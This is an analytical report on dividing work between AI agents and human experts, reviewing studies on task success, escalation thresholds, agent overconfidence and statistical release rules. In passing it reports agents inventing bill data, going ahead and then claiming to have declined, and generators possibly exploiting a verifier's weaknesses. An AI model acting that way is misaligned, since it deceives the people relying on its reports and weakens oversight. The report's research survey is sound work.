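Wang and colleagues illustrate one task and report one time saving. They refer to data-analysis "tasks" that Manus had failed but do not state how many they tried. The study contains only four data-analysis tasks, so the number is at most four and probably one or two. Agents got stuck at file navigation in 12.5% of data-analysis cases, which would be two of the 16 agent runs. The demonstration shows that the arrangement can work, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often it succeeds.

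It is also unclear whether the 68.7% saving accounts for the person's time. If an analyst needs 60 minutes alone, a 68.7% saving leaves about 19 minutes. If the analyst spent another 10 minutes finding the files and the researchers did not count them, the total is 29 minutes and the saving is about 52%.

The case was favourable in other ways. Manus stopped at the failed step, so the problem was easy to locate, whereas the agent with the bills carried on. The step came first, so the person had no earlier work by the agent to understand or repair. It also needed no expertise, unlike the steps for which organisations pay specialists to intervene. The researchers knew from the first run which step to take over, while a bank has to decide before it sees how a new file turns out. Giving the agent direct access to the files might have solved the problem without any human labour.

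### Assigning steps by programmability

Wang and colleagues propose a more general rule, which is to assign each step according to whether a computer program can do it reliably.

| Level | Examples | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Readily programmable | Cleaning a spreadsheet, coding a website | The agent |
| Half programmable | Designing a logo, producing a formatted Word document | Unsettled |
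| Less programmable | Reading figures from photographed or scanned bills | A person |

A readily programmable step has a fixed procedure that gives the right result every time. A script can process 10,000 rows faster than a person and with fewer mistakes. For a half-programmable step, the agent has to use an indirect method, such as writing a web page in code because it can't operate the design software a person would use. A less programmable step depends on seeing, and no script guarantees the result. Programming did not help one of the freelancers with the bills either. The freelancer tried text-recognition software, got poor results and gave up on it.

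At the bank, comparing a clean list of names with a sanctions list is readily programmable, while reading a crumpled ownership chart is less programmable. The bank might treat both as one step, so the rule can help it decide where to split the work. The rule gives no assignment for the middle level.

The study's results show why the rule can't replace measurement. Engineering was the agents' worst skill, at 25%, even though they work by programming. Wang and colleagues explain that agents often got stuck on parts of the tasks other than writing code, such as setting up software, starting servers and logging in to websites. An agent can therefore fail a step even when the main task is programmable. Programmability is still a reasonable guide to which steps to test first.

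### When workers choose for themselves

The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of the human runs. When they used AI for single steps, such as collecting ideas for a logo, they worked 24.3% faster than people without it. But they worked 17.7% slower when they relied on it for the whole task, and they spent much of that time reviewing and debugging its output.

These figures do not show that whole-task automation causes the delay. The freelancers chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues note that those with less expertise were more likely to hand over everything. Those freelancers might have been slow without AI too. The sample is also very small. Freelancers used AI for the whole task in only about three runs, a quarter of the roughly 12 that involved AI, so one slow freelancer could account for much of the result. Researchers would have to assign people to each way of working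 at random to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) based a whole system on the worker's choice. Cocoa is a document editor for scientific researchers in which an agent proposes a plan, such as a series of steps for reviewing the literature on a question. Users can edit the plan and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. The steps run one at a time, and users can correct a result, repeat a step or change the rest of the plan before going on. For instance, if the agent misses relevant papers, users can add them before the agent summarises the collection.

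In a lab study, 16 researchers could steer the agent better with Cocoa than with a chat-based alternative, and found it just as easy to use. Seven others used it for a week in their own research and assigned steps both to the agent and to themselves. But Cocoa lets people divide the work without measuring how well the agent does each step. That suits a researcher who knows the field and will read the result anyway. It would suit a bank less well, because two analysts with the same agent could divide identical files differently, with no evidence for either choice. Cocoa does have an advantage over the agent with the bills, because people can inspect each intermediate result before the next step uses it.

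### How far the dividing line has moved

All four agents in Wang and colleagues' study are now old. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to track what has changed since. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Three human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The paper calls the share of accepted projects an "automation rate", but it measures how often agents succeed, not how often they work without human checks.

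In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and ChatGPT Agent scored 1.3%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. More than half of the total rise came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released ten weeks apart, on September 1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)) and November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

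Better models explain only part of the increase. The original tests allowed each agent at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, allowed up to 24 hours, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Changing the software around a model can therefore make an organisation's old measurements obsolete, even if the model stays the same.

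The bank also can't use the index to see which steps have improved, because the index scores finished projects. A single bad step can make a whole project fail. In the 2025 tests, for example, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files. The bank can't assume that agents master short jobs before long ones, since the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Current models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A high score in one setting also may not carry over to another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

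For these reasons, the bank has to repeat its own step tests whenever the model or the surrounding software changes. Reading scanned documents is an obvious step to retest. Wang and colleagues gave that work to people because agents in 2025 were poor at reading images, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. The bank would still have to test the new model on its own scans, because ownership records differ from charts. It should also retest the steps the agent already does, because a new version may fail at steps the old one handled.

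The scoring method needs retesting too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models agreed with those of human evaluators, at about 3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It had not opened and inspected the files as carefully as a person would. A bank that relied on such a judge would return steps to the agent too early, so the bank needs fresh human scores for each new version of the agent.

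## Freelance platforms that combine agents with human experts

The researchers who used Manus learned which step a person should do after a first run failed, but a company that sells finished work can't wait for that. Toloka, which runs a network of human experts, sells finished work through a service called Tendem. *Tendem* (Chernyshev, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service works and compares it with freelancers and with an agent working alone.

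### How Tendem divides a job

1. The client describes the job in plain language and attaches any files.
2. An AI agent reads the files and asks questions about anything unclear.
3. The agent breaks the job into steps and puts a gate on each critical or risky one, where a human expert supervises.
4. The system picks an expert with the right skills and estimates the time.
5. The agent does the work, and the expert corrects it or takes over where the agent reaches its limits.
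6. Automated checks run on the agent's and the expert's work, for example to see whether totals add up and citations match their sources.
7. When the work is complete, further automated checks compare it with the client's requirements and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.
8. The system delivers the result or returns it for more work.

An expert can enter a job in two ways. The agent may mark a step as risky in its plan, before anyone has seen any output, or something may go wrong during the work, such as a failed check or two sources that disagree. The first way depends on the agent's judgement of risk. An agent like the one that invented bill data might not mark reading the bills as risky, and then only later checks could catch the error. Chernyshev and colleagues give no calibrated threshold, meaning a level of uncertainty that past results have tied to a known error rate. They are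 also inconsistent about the last check, saying in one passage that a human reviewer examines every result and in another that the reviewer examines only the uncertain ones.

### The test on 94 tasks

Toloka commissioned practitioners to write 94 tasks modelled on common freelance work in sales, operations, marketing and analysis. Tendem and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent each did all 94 tasks, as did freelancers hired on the marketplace Upwork. A human rater then judged each result, without knowing its source, as "good" (ready for the client), "mediocre" (needing some edits) or "bad" (needing substantial rework).

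| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Mediocre | 16.0% | 25.5% | 19.1% |
| Bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Declined the task | 1.1% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Median price | $32.0 | $50.0 | by subscription |
| Mean price | $69.2 | $48.0 | by subscription |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | 0.1 hours |

Tendem's largest lead over the freelancers was in completeness, where it scored 81.9% against their 59.6%. Its lead in accuracy was about half as large (74.5% against 63.8%).

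Tendem's median price per task is lower than the freelancers', but its mean price is higher. The median is the price of the middle task, so raising the prices of the most expensive tasks increases the mean but not the median. For example, if nine tasks cost $32 each and a tenth, on which an expert spent many hours, costs $404, the median is $32 and the mean is $69.20. Chernyshev and colleagues attribute the gap between Tendem's median and mean to a small number of complex tasks that needed extra expert work, though they do not report how many.

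A client with one ordinary task may care most about the median price, but an organisation that sends all its work to the service pays the mean. For all 94 tasks, the means imply totals of about $6,500 for Tendem and $4,500 for the freelancers. Tendem produced 70 good results and the freelancers 50, so each good result cost about $93 from Tendem and $90 from the freelancers. On these figures, Tendem delivers more good results sooner, at about the same cost for each. Clients may have to pay Tendem more than these figures suggest, because Chernyshev and colleagues define price as the cost of human labour and AI usage, and a commercial price would normally add a margin.

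### How far the test supports Tendem

Toloka designed the tasks, recruited the raters and owns the product, but it published the tasks and all the outputs, so outsiders can grade them again. Regrading would be worthwhile because only one rater judged each task, though many were spot-checked, and nobody measured how often two raters would agree. The 21-point lead over the freelancers is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks the company chose, but a simple 95% interval, which treats the two sets of results as independent, runs from about 8 to 35 points.

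The choice of freelancers may matter more. Toloka preferred the cheapest applicant with a job success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer, and accepted the bid without negotiation. Tendem was therefore compared with inexpensive freelancers, who received no instructions about using AI. Tendem also checked its results before delivery, while Chernyshev and colleagues describe no such check on the freelancers' work. For Tendem's average cost, a client could have paid a freelancer the usual $48 and a second person $21 to review the work. Such a review, with no agent involved, might have caught many of the omissions that account for Tendem's lead in completeness.

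The test also cannot show whether the gates work. Chernyshev and colleagues attribute the gains to the whole system, but they never ran Tendem with a part removed. They did test its agent alone on public benchmarks, where it performed about as well as ChatGPT Agent. It scored 71.0% against ChatGPT Agent's 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and 39.0% against 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That suggests people contributed much of Tendem's 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent, although those benchmarks score short answers, not client-ready files. To compare the gates with the final review, Toloka would have to run the same tasks with the agent alone, with gates only, with a final review only, and with both.

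Toloka's *Connect your AI agent to human experts via MCP*, updated in June 2026, describes a later version of Tendem that a customer's own AI assistant can call as a tool. The assistant writes the brief, the customer approves a price, and a human expert does the task. The work then goes through an automated check and a second person's review. The expert now does the whole task the assistant sends, so the 2025 results do not measure this arrangement. The guide advises customers to set fixed rules for when the assistant should ask for help, such as having a person verify all financial data, rather than relying only on the assistant's judgement.

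Toloka's partner Nebius still advertises the older figures, a 22.3-point gain in completeness and a 53% saving in time, as a way of reducing liability "in high-stakes environments". Both figures come from the comparison with low-priced freelancers, and Chernyshev and colleagues say Tendem is not intended for high-stakes decisions.

### Upwork's simple jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork's own study, tested agents with and without expert feedback on 322 jobs that clients had posted on the platform and paid for. All were simple jobs with a fixed price and a single deliverable. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A job counted as complete only if the result passed every critical and important criterion. When an agent failed, the expert explained what was wrong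 on each criterion, and the agent usually got a second attempt.

| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 19% |

The company publishes the results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index, under the headline claim that working with people raised completion rates "by up to 70%". The nearest figure in the paper is GPT-5's relative gain of 71%, a rise of 14 percentage points from a low baseline. About two-thirds of GPT-5's jobs were still incomplete after the feedback. Claude alone completed more jobs than GPT-5 did with an expert's help, so a client using GPT-5 would have gained more by switching to Claude than by adding the expert.

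Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the agents a second attempt without feedback, so part of the gain may come from trying twice. If GPT-5 had the same 19.6% chance on every job and every attempt, unaided retries would complete 19.6% of the failed jobs, compared with the 19.0% that retries with feedback completed. But some jobs are much harder than others, and the failed ones are harder than average, so unaided retries would probably complete fewer than 19.6%, though the study gives no way to tell how many fewer.

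The criteria have problems too. One of the sample jobs on Upwork's page for the index is a medical blog post on a topic the client promised to send later, but the expert's criteria require a particular title about the causes of obesity and repeated mentions of a particular doctor. An agent could meet these criteria only if it saw them in advance, and the procedure in the paper does include them in the agent's inputs. A real client's brief would not contain them. Yi and colleagues also did not measure whether two experts would grade the same work the same way.

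The index also does not support broad conclusions about freelance work. Rabinovich (2025) states in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that simple jobs of this kind make up less than 6% of the value of work sold on Upwork, and that the index does not measure tone and style. Upwork concludes that the best results come from people and agents working together, but no freelancer did the same jobs alone under the same criteria. The company also earns its money from human freelancers. The completion rates are out of date, because the three models date from 2025 and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since.

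### Feedback or takeover

In Upwork's study, an expert checked the agent's result and explained its faults, but the agent produced the next version, which someone then had to check too. In a takeover, the expert produces the result. The companies call both arrangements "human in the loop".

Suppose the bank's agent gets 20 of 100 risk ratings wrong and the analyst reviewing them spots all 20 errors. If she writes comments and the agent corrects a fifth of the errors, as in Upwork's study, the number of correct ratings rises from 80 to 84. If she redoes the 20 ratings herself and gets 95% right, it rises to 99. Even if these files are so difficult that she gets only 60% right, it rises to 92. The bank therefore has to measure how often its agent succeeds after feedback, because it can't infer that rate from the agent's first-attempt success rate or the analyst's own.

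Feedback helps when the agent misunderstood the job or left something out, but it can't give the agent an ability or tool it lacks. Upwork's agents had no access to the web, so no amount of expert feedback would have let them complete one sample job, which was to copy every bank listed on a website into a spreadsheet. Each additional round of feedback may also help less than the one before. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve to Claude's results over three attempts and estimated that it would never complete more than 57% of the jobs. The estimate is very rough because the curve had three adjustable values and they had only three data points.

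To decide when an expert is worth the money, they calculate the expected net value of each way of working:

expected net value = s × V − c

Here s is the chance of success, V is what a successful result is worth and c is the cost. A more expensive method with costs c₂ and success rate s₂ beats a cheaper one with c₁ and s₁ when the task is worth more than:

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

If feedback adds an average of $10 per job and raises Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. Most jobs in the index had budgets between $10 and $200, so feedback would be worth its cost on only some of them.

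The formula assigns a failed job a value of zero, but a failure can also cause a loss, L. In that case, V + L has to exceed the break-even value, rather than V alone. A sanctions check might be worth $20 to the bank if done correctly, but a mistake could cost the bank thousands. Spending the $10 would then be worthwhile, and a takeover might be even better.

### When the agent hires the person

On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, an agent can decide that a step needs a person and offer to pay someone to do it. The agent connects to the site through software, posts a task and chooses among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the work is done. Typical tasks require someone to be physically present, such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. The bank's agent could use the site to have someone confirm that a new customer's office exists.

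RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but the site has far less work than that number suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 public listings on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker. People had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer; the range reflects conflicting counts in the paper. On May 31, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on its rival Human Pages, and none on a third site. Of the 981 listings, 531 were already cancelled.

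It is harder to say how many of the employers are agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) came through software channels, but people can use those channels too, and agents can post through the ordinary website. Among 779 listings that offered real tasks, YeckehZaare found 72 labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 names. The labels are unreliable. In February, all 99 listings from the software channels carried the label "human", so applicants could not tell whether a person or an agent was hiring.

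An agent can't check physical work itself, so someone has to prove to it that the work was done. YeckehZaare found that posters asked for a photo in 37% of the 779 tasks and for proof of the worker's identity in 31%. The advertised price does not reflect these requests. Photo requests were more common in listings labelled as coming from agents (57%) than in those labelled human (35%), but the agent listings came from so few names that a handful of posters could account for the difference. Workers get less assurance in return. Of 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

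The law does not settle who has obligations to a worker hired by an AI agent. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer points out that an agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the employer might be the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform. It is also unclear whether the worker is an employee. The hardest case is an unlawful project that an agent has split into harmless-looking errands. No worker knows the purpose, and the person who gave the agent its goal may not have foreseen the errands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this a diffusion of responsibility along the chain from user to agent to worker.

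Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that platforms disclose whether an agent is hiring and protect workers' payments. Those measures would help workers get paid, but they would not establish who is responsible for the task. A bank could establish this for its own tasks by having a named employee approve each one and hiring the worker in the bank's name.

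## Setting the threshold for handing work to an expert

Toloka advises its customers to give an AI assistant fixed rules for when to ask for help, but an organisation still has to choose the rules. It can let the agent estimate its own chance of being right and escalate when the estimate is too low. Or it can have experts grade a sample of the agent's work and use the grades to decide which outputs may skip review.

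Selective prediction and learning to defer both come from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In selective prediction, which Geifman and El-Yaniv applied to neural networks in 2017, a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low, so it answers fewer cases but gets a larger share of them right. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, the classifier passes some cases to a human expert and is trained to account for how well the expert is likely to do. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these methods don't transfer directly to agents. An agent whose confidence drops at step four may already have relied on a wrong guess from step two or sent a payment.

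### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for escalation from two costs. Escalating a case costs r, the labour of the person who handles it. Acting without review costs nothing if the agent is right and e if it is wrong. If the agent's chance of being right is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × e. Escalation is cheaper when r is less than that amount, which rearranges to:

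escalate when p < 1 − r/e

Suppose a risk rating takes $10 of an analyst's time and a wrong rating costs the bank $40. The threshold is then 1 − 10/40, so the agent should act if its chance of rating the file correctly is above 75%. At 80%, acting has an expected cost of $8, which is less than the analyst's $10, so the agent should act. At 70%, the expected cost is $12, so it should escalate. If a wrong rating costs $200, the threshold rises to 95%.

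The formula assumes that the analyst always gets the rating right. If she gets 5% wrong, escalating costs an average of $12, and the threshold in the $40 example falls to 70%. The formula also assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. An agent that overestimates its chances by 10 points will act on files where its true chance is 65%, at an expected cost of $14 instead of $10. The bank could correct a constant bias by raising the threshold to 85%, but a single threshold can't correct a bias that varies between kinds of file.

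Because a cost threshold applies to each case separately, the released results as a whole can still exceed an error tolerance. If the agent has a 99% chance of being right on half the files and 80% on the rest, a 75% threshold releases every file, and 10.5% of the ratings are wrong. A bank with a 5% tolerance could not accept that, even though acting on each file was cheaper than reviewing it.

### The thresholds eight models use

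DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A prediction was correct if it matched what the people in the data had done. Each prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its answer or escalate the case.

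All the models escalated less when the hint stated a higher accuracy. The researchers fitted a line to each model's choices and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. These thresholds differed greatly between models.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
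| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

On the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half its cases even with perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not specify how serious an error would be. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points, perhaps without noticing. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

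The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Unbiased errors would be overestimates about half the time, so the models lean towards overconfidence, but not uniformly. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. In individual conditions, however, its estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. These inferences are indirect because they assume that a model responds to its own estimate in the same way as to a hint.

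### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice, with and without extra reasoning before it answered.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
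| Hint, cost and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely improved Qwen's choices until it was also allowed to reason. With both changes, it still made the more expensive choice in about one in five cases.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

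Without the hint, the model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up its accuracy figure, usually 75–85%. At a cost ratio of four, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a threshold, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. An organisation could supply that estimate from its own measurements, such as the agent's compliance rate on files with foreign owners.

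### Agents' estimates of their own success

An agent's estimates of its own success don't necessarily improve on longer tasks, even though it has more evidence about how its work is going. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

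A threshold can work with estimates that are too high, provided that failures get lower estimates than successes. Here the estimates barely distinguished the two. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would give 50%. An organisation could correct for the overestimation by reading "73%" as 35%, but this would not help it separate good solutions from bad ones.

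Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct. The share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it did not help distinguish them. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for bad solutions more, although the difference could be due to chance.

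Overconfidence also appears in later tests. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that every model tested on command-line tasks overestimated its success, by 13 to 41 points. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports, however, that training on whether tasks eventually succeeded turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early warning of failure.

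### Knowing when not to act

An agent can be capable of a step and still have good reason to stop, for example because two documents name different owners. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise such reasons. It used 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a conflict between records. An agent passes a pair if it carries out the sound task and either declines the faulty one or asks about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

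The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but 59.1% of the faulty ones. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at declining them. The models did worst on conflicting evidence, where they passed 28% of pairs. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures.

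Some failures would also distort an organisation's escalation records. In 17.8% of the runs on faulty tasks, the agent did not act but also did not clearly refuse or ask for help, so at a bank nobody would know to pick up the file. In 2.6%, it went ahead and then claimed to have declined. Half the tasks in the benchmark are faulty, a far higher share than in most real work, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would go wrong in a bank. The models also all date from May 2026 or earlier.

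Software can check some of these conditions without relying on the agent's judgement. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose blocking an action if a required field is empty, if nobody can confirm the facts it depends on, or if nobody has authorised it. In their preliminary test of 144 scenarios, such checks blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left 75–92% of authorised scenarios usable. They could stop the bank's agent from rating a file without an ownership record, but they can't detect a wrong rating based on a complete file.

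### A release rule tested on expert grades

Cho and Sun propose a statistical test for setting this threshold in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their workflow, one AI model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, gives it a score from 0 to 1 with comments. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer and the verifier scores it again. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the maximum number of attempts. The first answer to reach that score within the limit is released without expert review. If none does, an expert takes the task.

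Lowering the required score or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of tasks released, but Cho and Sun prove that either change can raise or lower the error rate. On hard financial questions with a required score of 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that passed later, possibly because a generator that receives the verifier's feedback can find answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes this risk.

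The method therefore uses expert grades to find out which rules are safe:

1. The organisation lists its candidate rules and sets an error tolerance. It also sets the highest chance it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds the tolerance.
2. It runs the workflow on pilot tasks and assigns each task one of the candidate scores at random.
3. When an answer reaches the assigned score, an expert grades it as right or wrong. If it passed on the third attempt, the grade counts for every rule with that score and a limit of three or more attempts. It does not count for rules with other scores, which might have released a different answer.
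4. An exact binomial test calculates, for each rule, how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were equal to the tolerance. A very small probability is evidence that the rule is safe.
5. A correction makes the tests stricter to account for the number of rules.
6. The organisation chooses the approved rule that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If the tests approve no rule, every task goes to an expert.

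The resulting guarantee requires independent pilot tasks that resemble the tasks the organisation will receive later. If that condition is met, the guarantee holds regardless of how the AI models work or whether the verifier's scores are accurate.

### Why one rule needs 59 correct outputs

The simplest case is a single rule, chosen in advance, with a 5% error tolerance and 95% confidence. If the rule's true error rate were exactly 5%, each released output would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of n correct outputs in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The organisation wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

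0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs experts to evaluate 59 outputs and find no errors. The 95% means that a rule with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. With only 58 outputs, a rule with a 5% error rate would pass 5.1% of the time. Manufacturers can use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect, according to Quality Digest.

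A safe rule can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of producing 59 correct outputs in a row. An organisation can instead plan a larger test that allows up to one error in 93 outputs or up to four in 181. It has to choose the size beforehand, because adding 34 outputs after finding an error in the first 59 would give the rule a second chance to pass by luck.

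The number of error-free outputs required grows quickly as the tolerance falls. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a tolerance of 0.1% would require about 2,995. The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every mistake. If they miss half, a 5% tolerance requires 119 outputs instead of 59, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026).

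Testing several candidate rules requires more evidence because each could pass by luck. If an organisation tested 30 rules that all had a 5% error rate, each on its own 59 outputs, there would be a 77% chance that at least one would pass. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of passing a bad rule by the number of rules. With two rules, each then needs 72 correct outputs, and with 30 rules, each needs 125. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a similar example with a 10% tolerance and 90% confidence, where testing ten candidate cutoffs instead of one raises the requirement from 22 to 44.

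Cho and Sun use a less wasteful correction called weighted Holm. It tests the rules with the strongest evidence first, and each approval makes the next test slightly easier to pass. They also give an easier test to rules that allow the maximum number of attempts, because these release the most answers at a given score. In their case study, with 90% confidence and 30 rules, 88 error-free outputs were enough to approve a ten-attempt rule, and 118 were enough for any other.

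### Results on financial questions

The case study used 8,495 questions about company reports, many of which require figures from several tables. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and GPT-6 Luna verified them. On the 7,495 questions used for calibration, accuracy rose from 53.60% on the first attempt to 88.65% on the tenth. Releasing the tenth attempt at every question would have produced an error rate of 11.35%, more than twice the 5% that Cho and Sun allowed. They tested the selected rules on the other 1,000 questions and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert evaluations. For comparison, they tried rules that use no expert evaluations and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

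| Method | Expert evaluations | Released without review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated rule | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated rule | 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| Calibrated rule | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated rule | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
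| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | None | 1.30% | 0% |

The average automation rate rises smoothly with the number of evaluations, but each calibration was close to all or nothing. With 1,000 evaluations, 27 of the 30 calibrations resulted in no approved rule. The other three resulted in the rule that requires a perfect score within ten attempts, which releases 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 evaluations, 29 of the 30 resulted in that rule. The AI's work did not change. The extra evaluations only made it more likely that the organisation had enough evidence to use it.

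This also explains why the error rate hardly changes. The rate comes almost entirely from one rule, which released the same 250 answers each time, three of them wrong. The 95% interval for three errors in 250 answers is about 0.4% to 3.5%, so the rule appears to meet the tolerance comfortably.

Even with 5,000 evaluations, about three quarters of the questions still went to experts. This may be partly because Cho and Sun allowed only three required scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00). The approved rule had far fewer errors than the tolerance permitted, while the rule requiring five scores of at least 0.95 released three times as many answers and only narrowly exceeded the tolerance. A rule between the two might release many more answers within the tolerance, but adding candidate rules would require more evidence.

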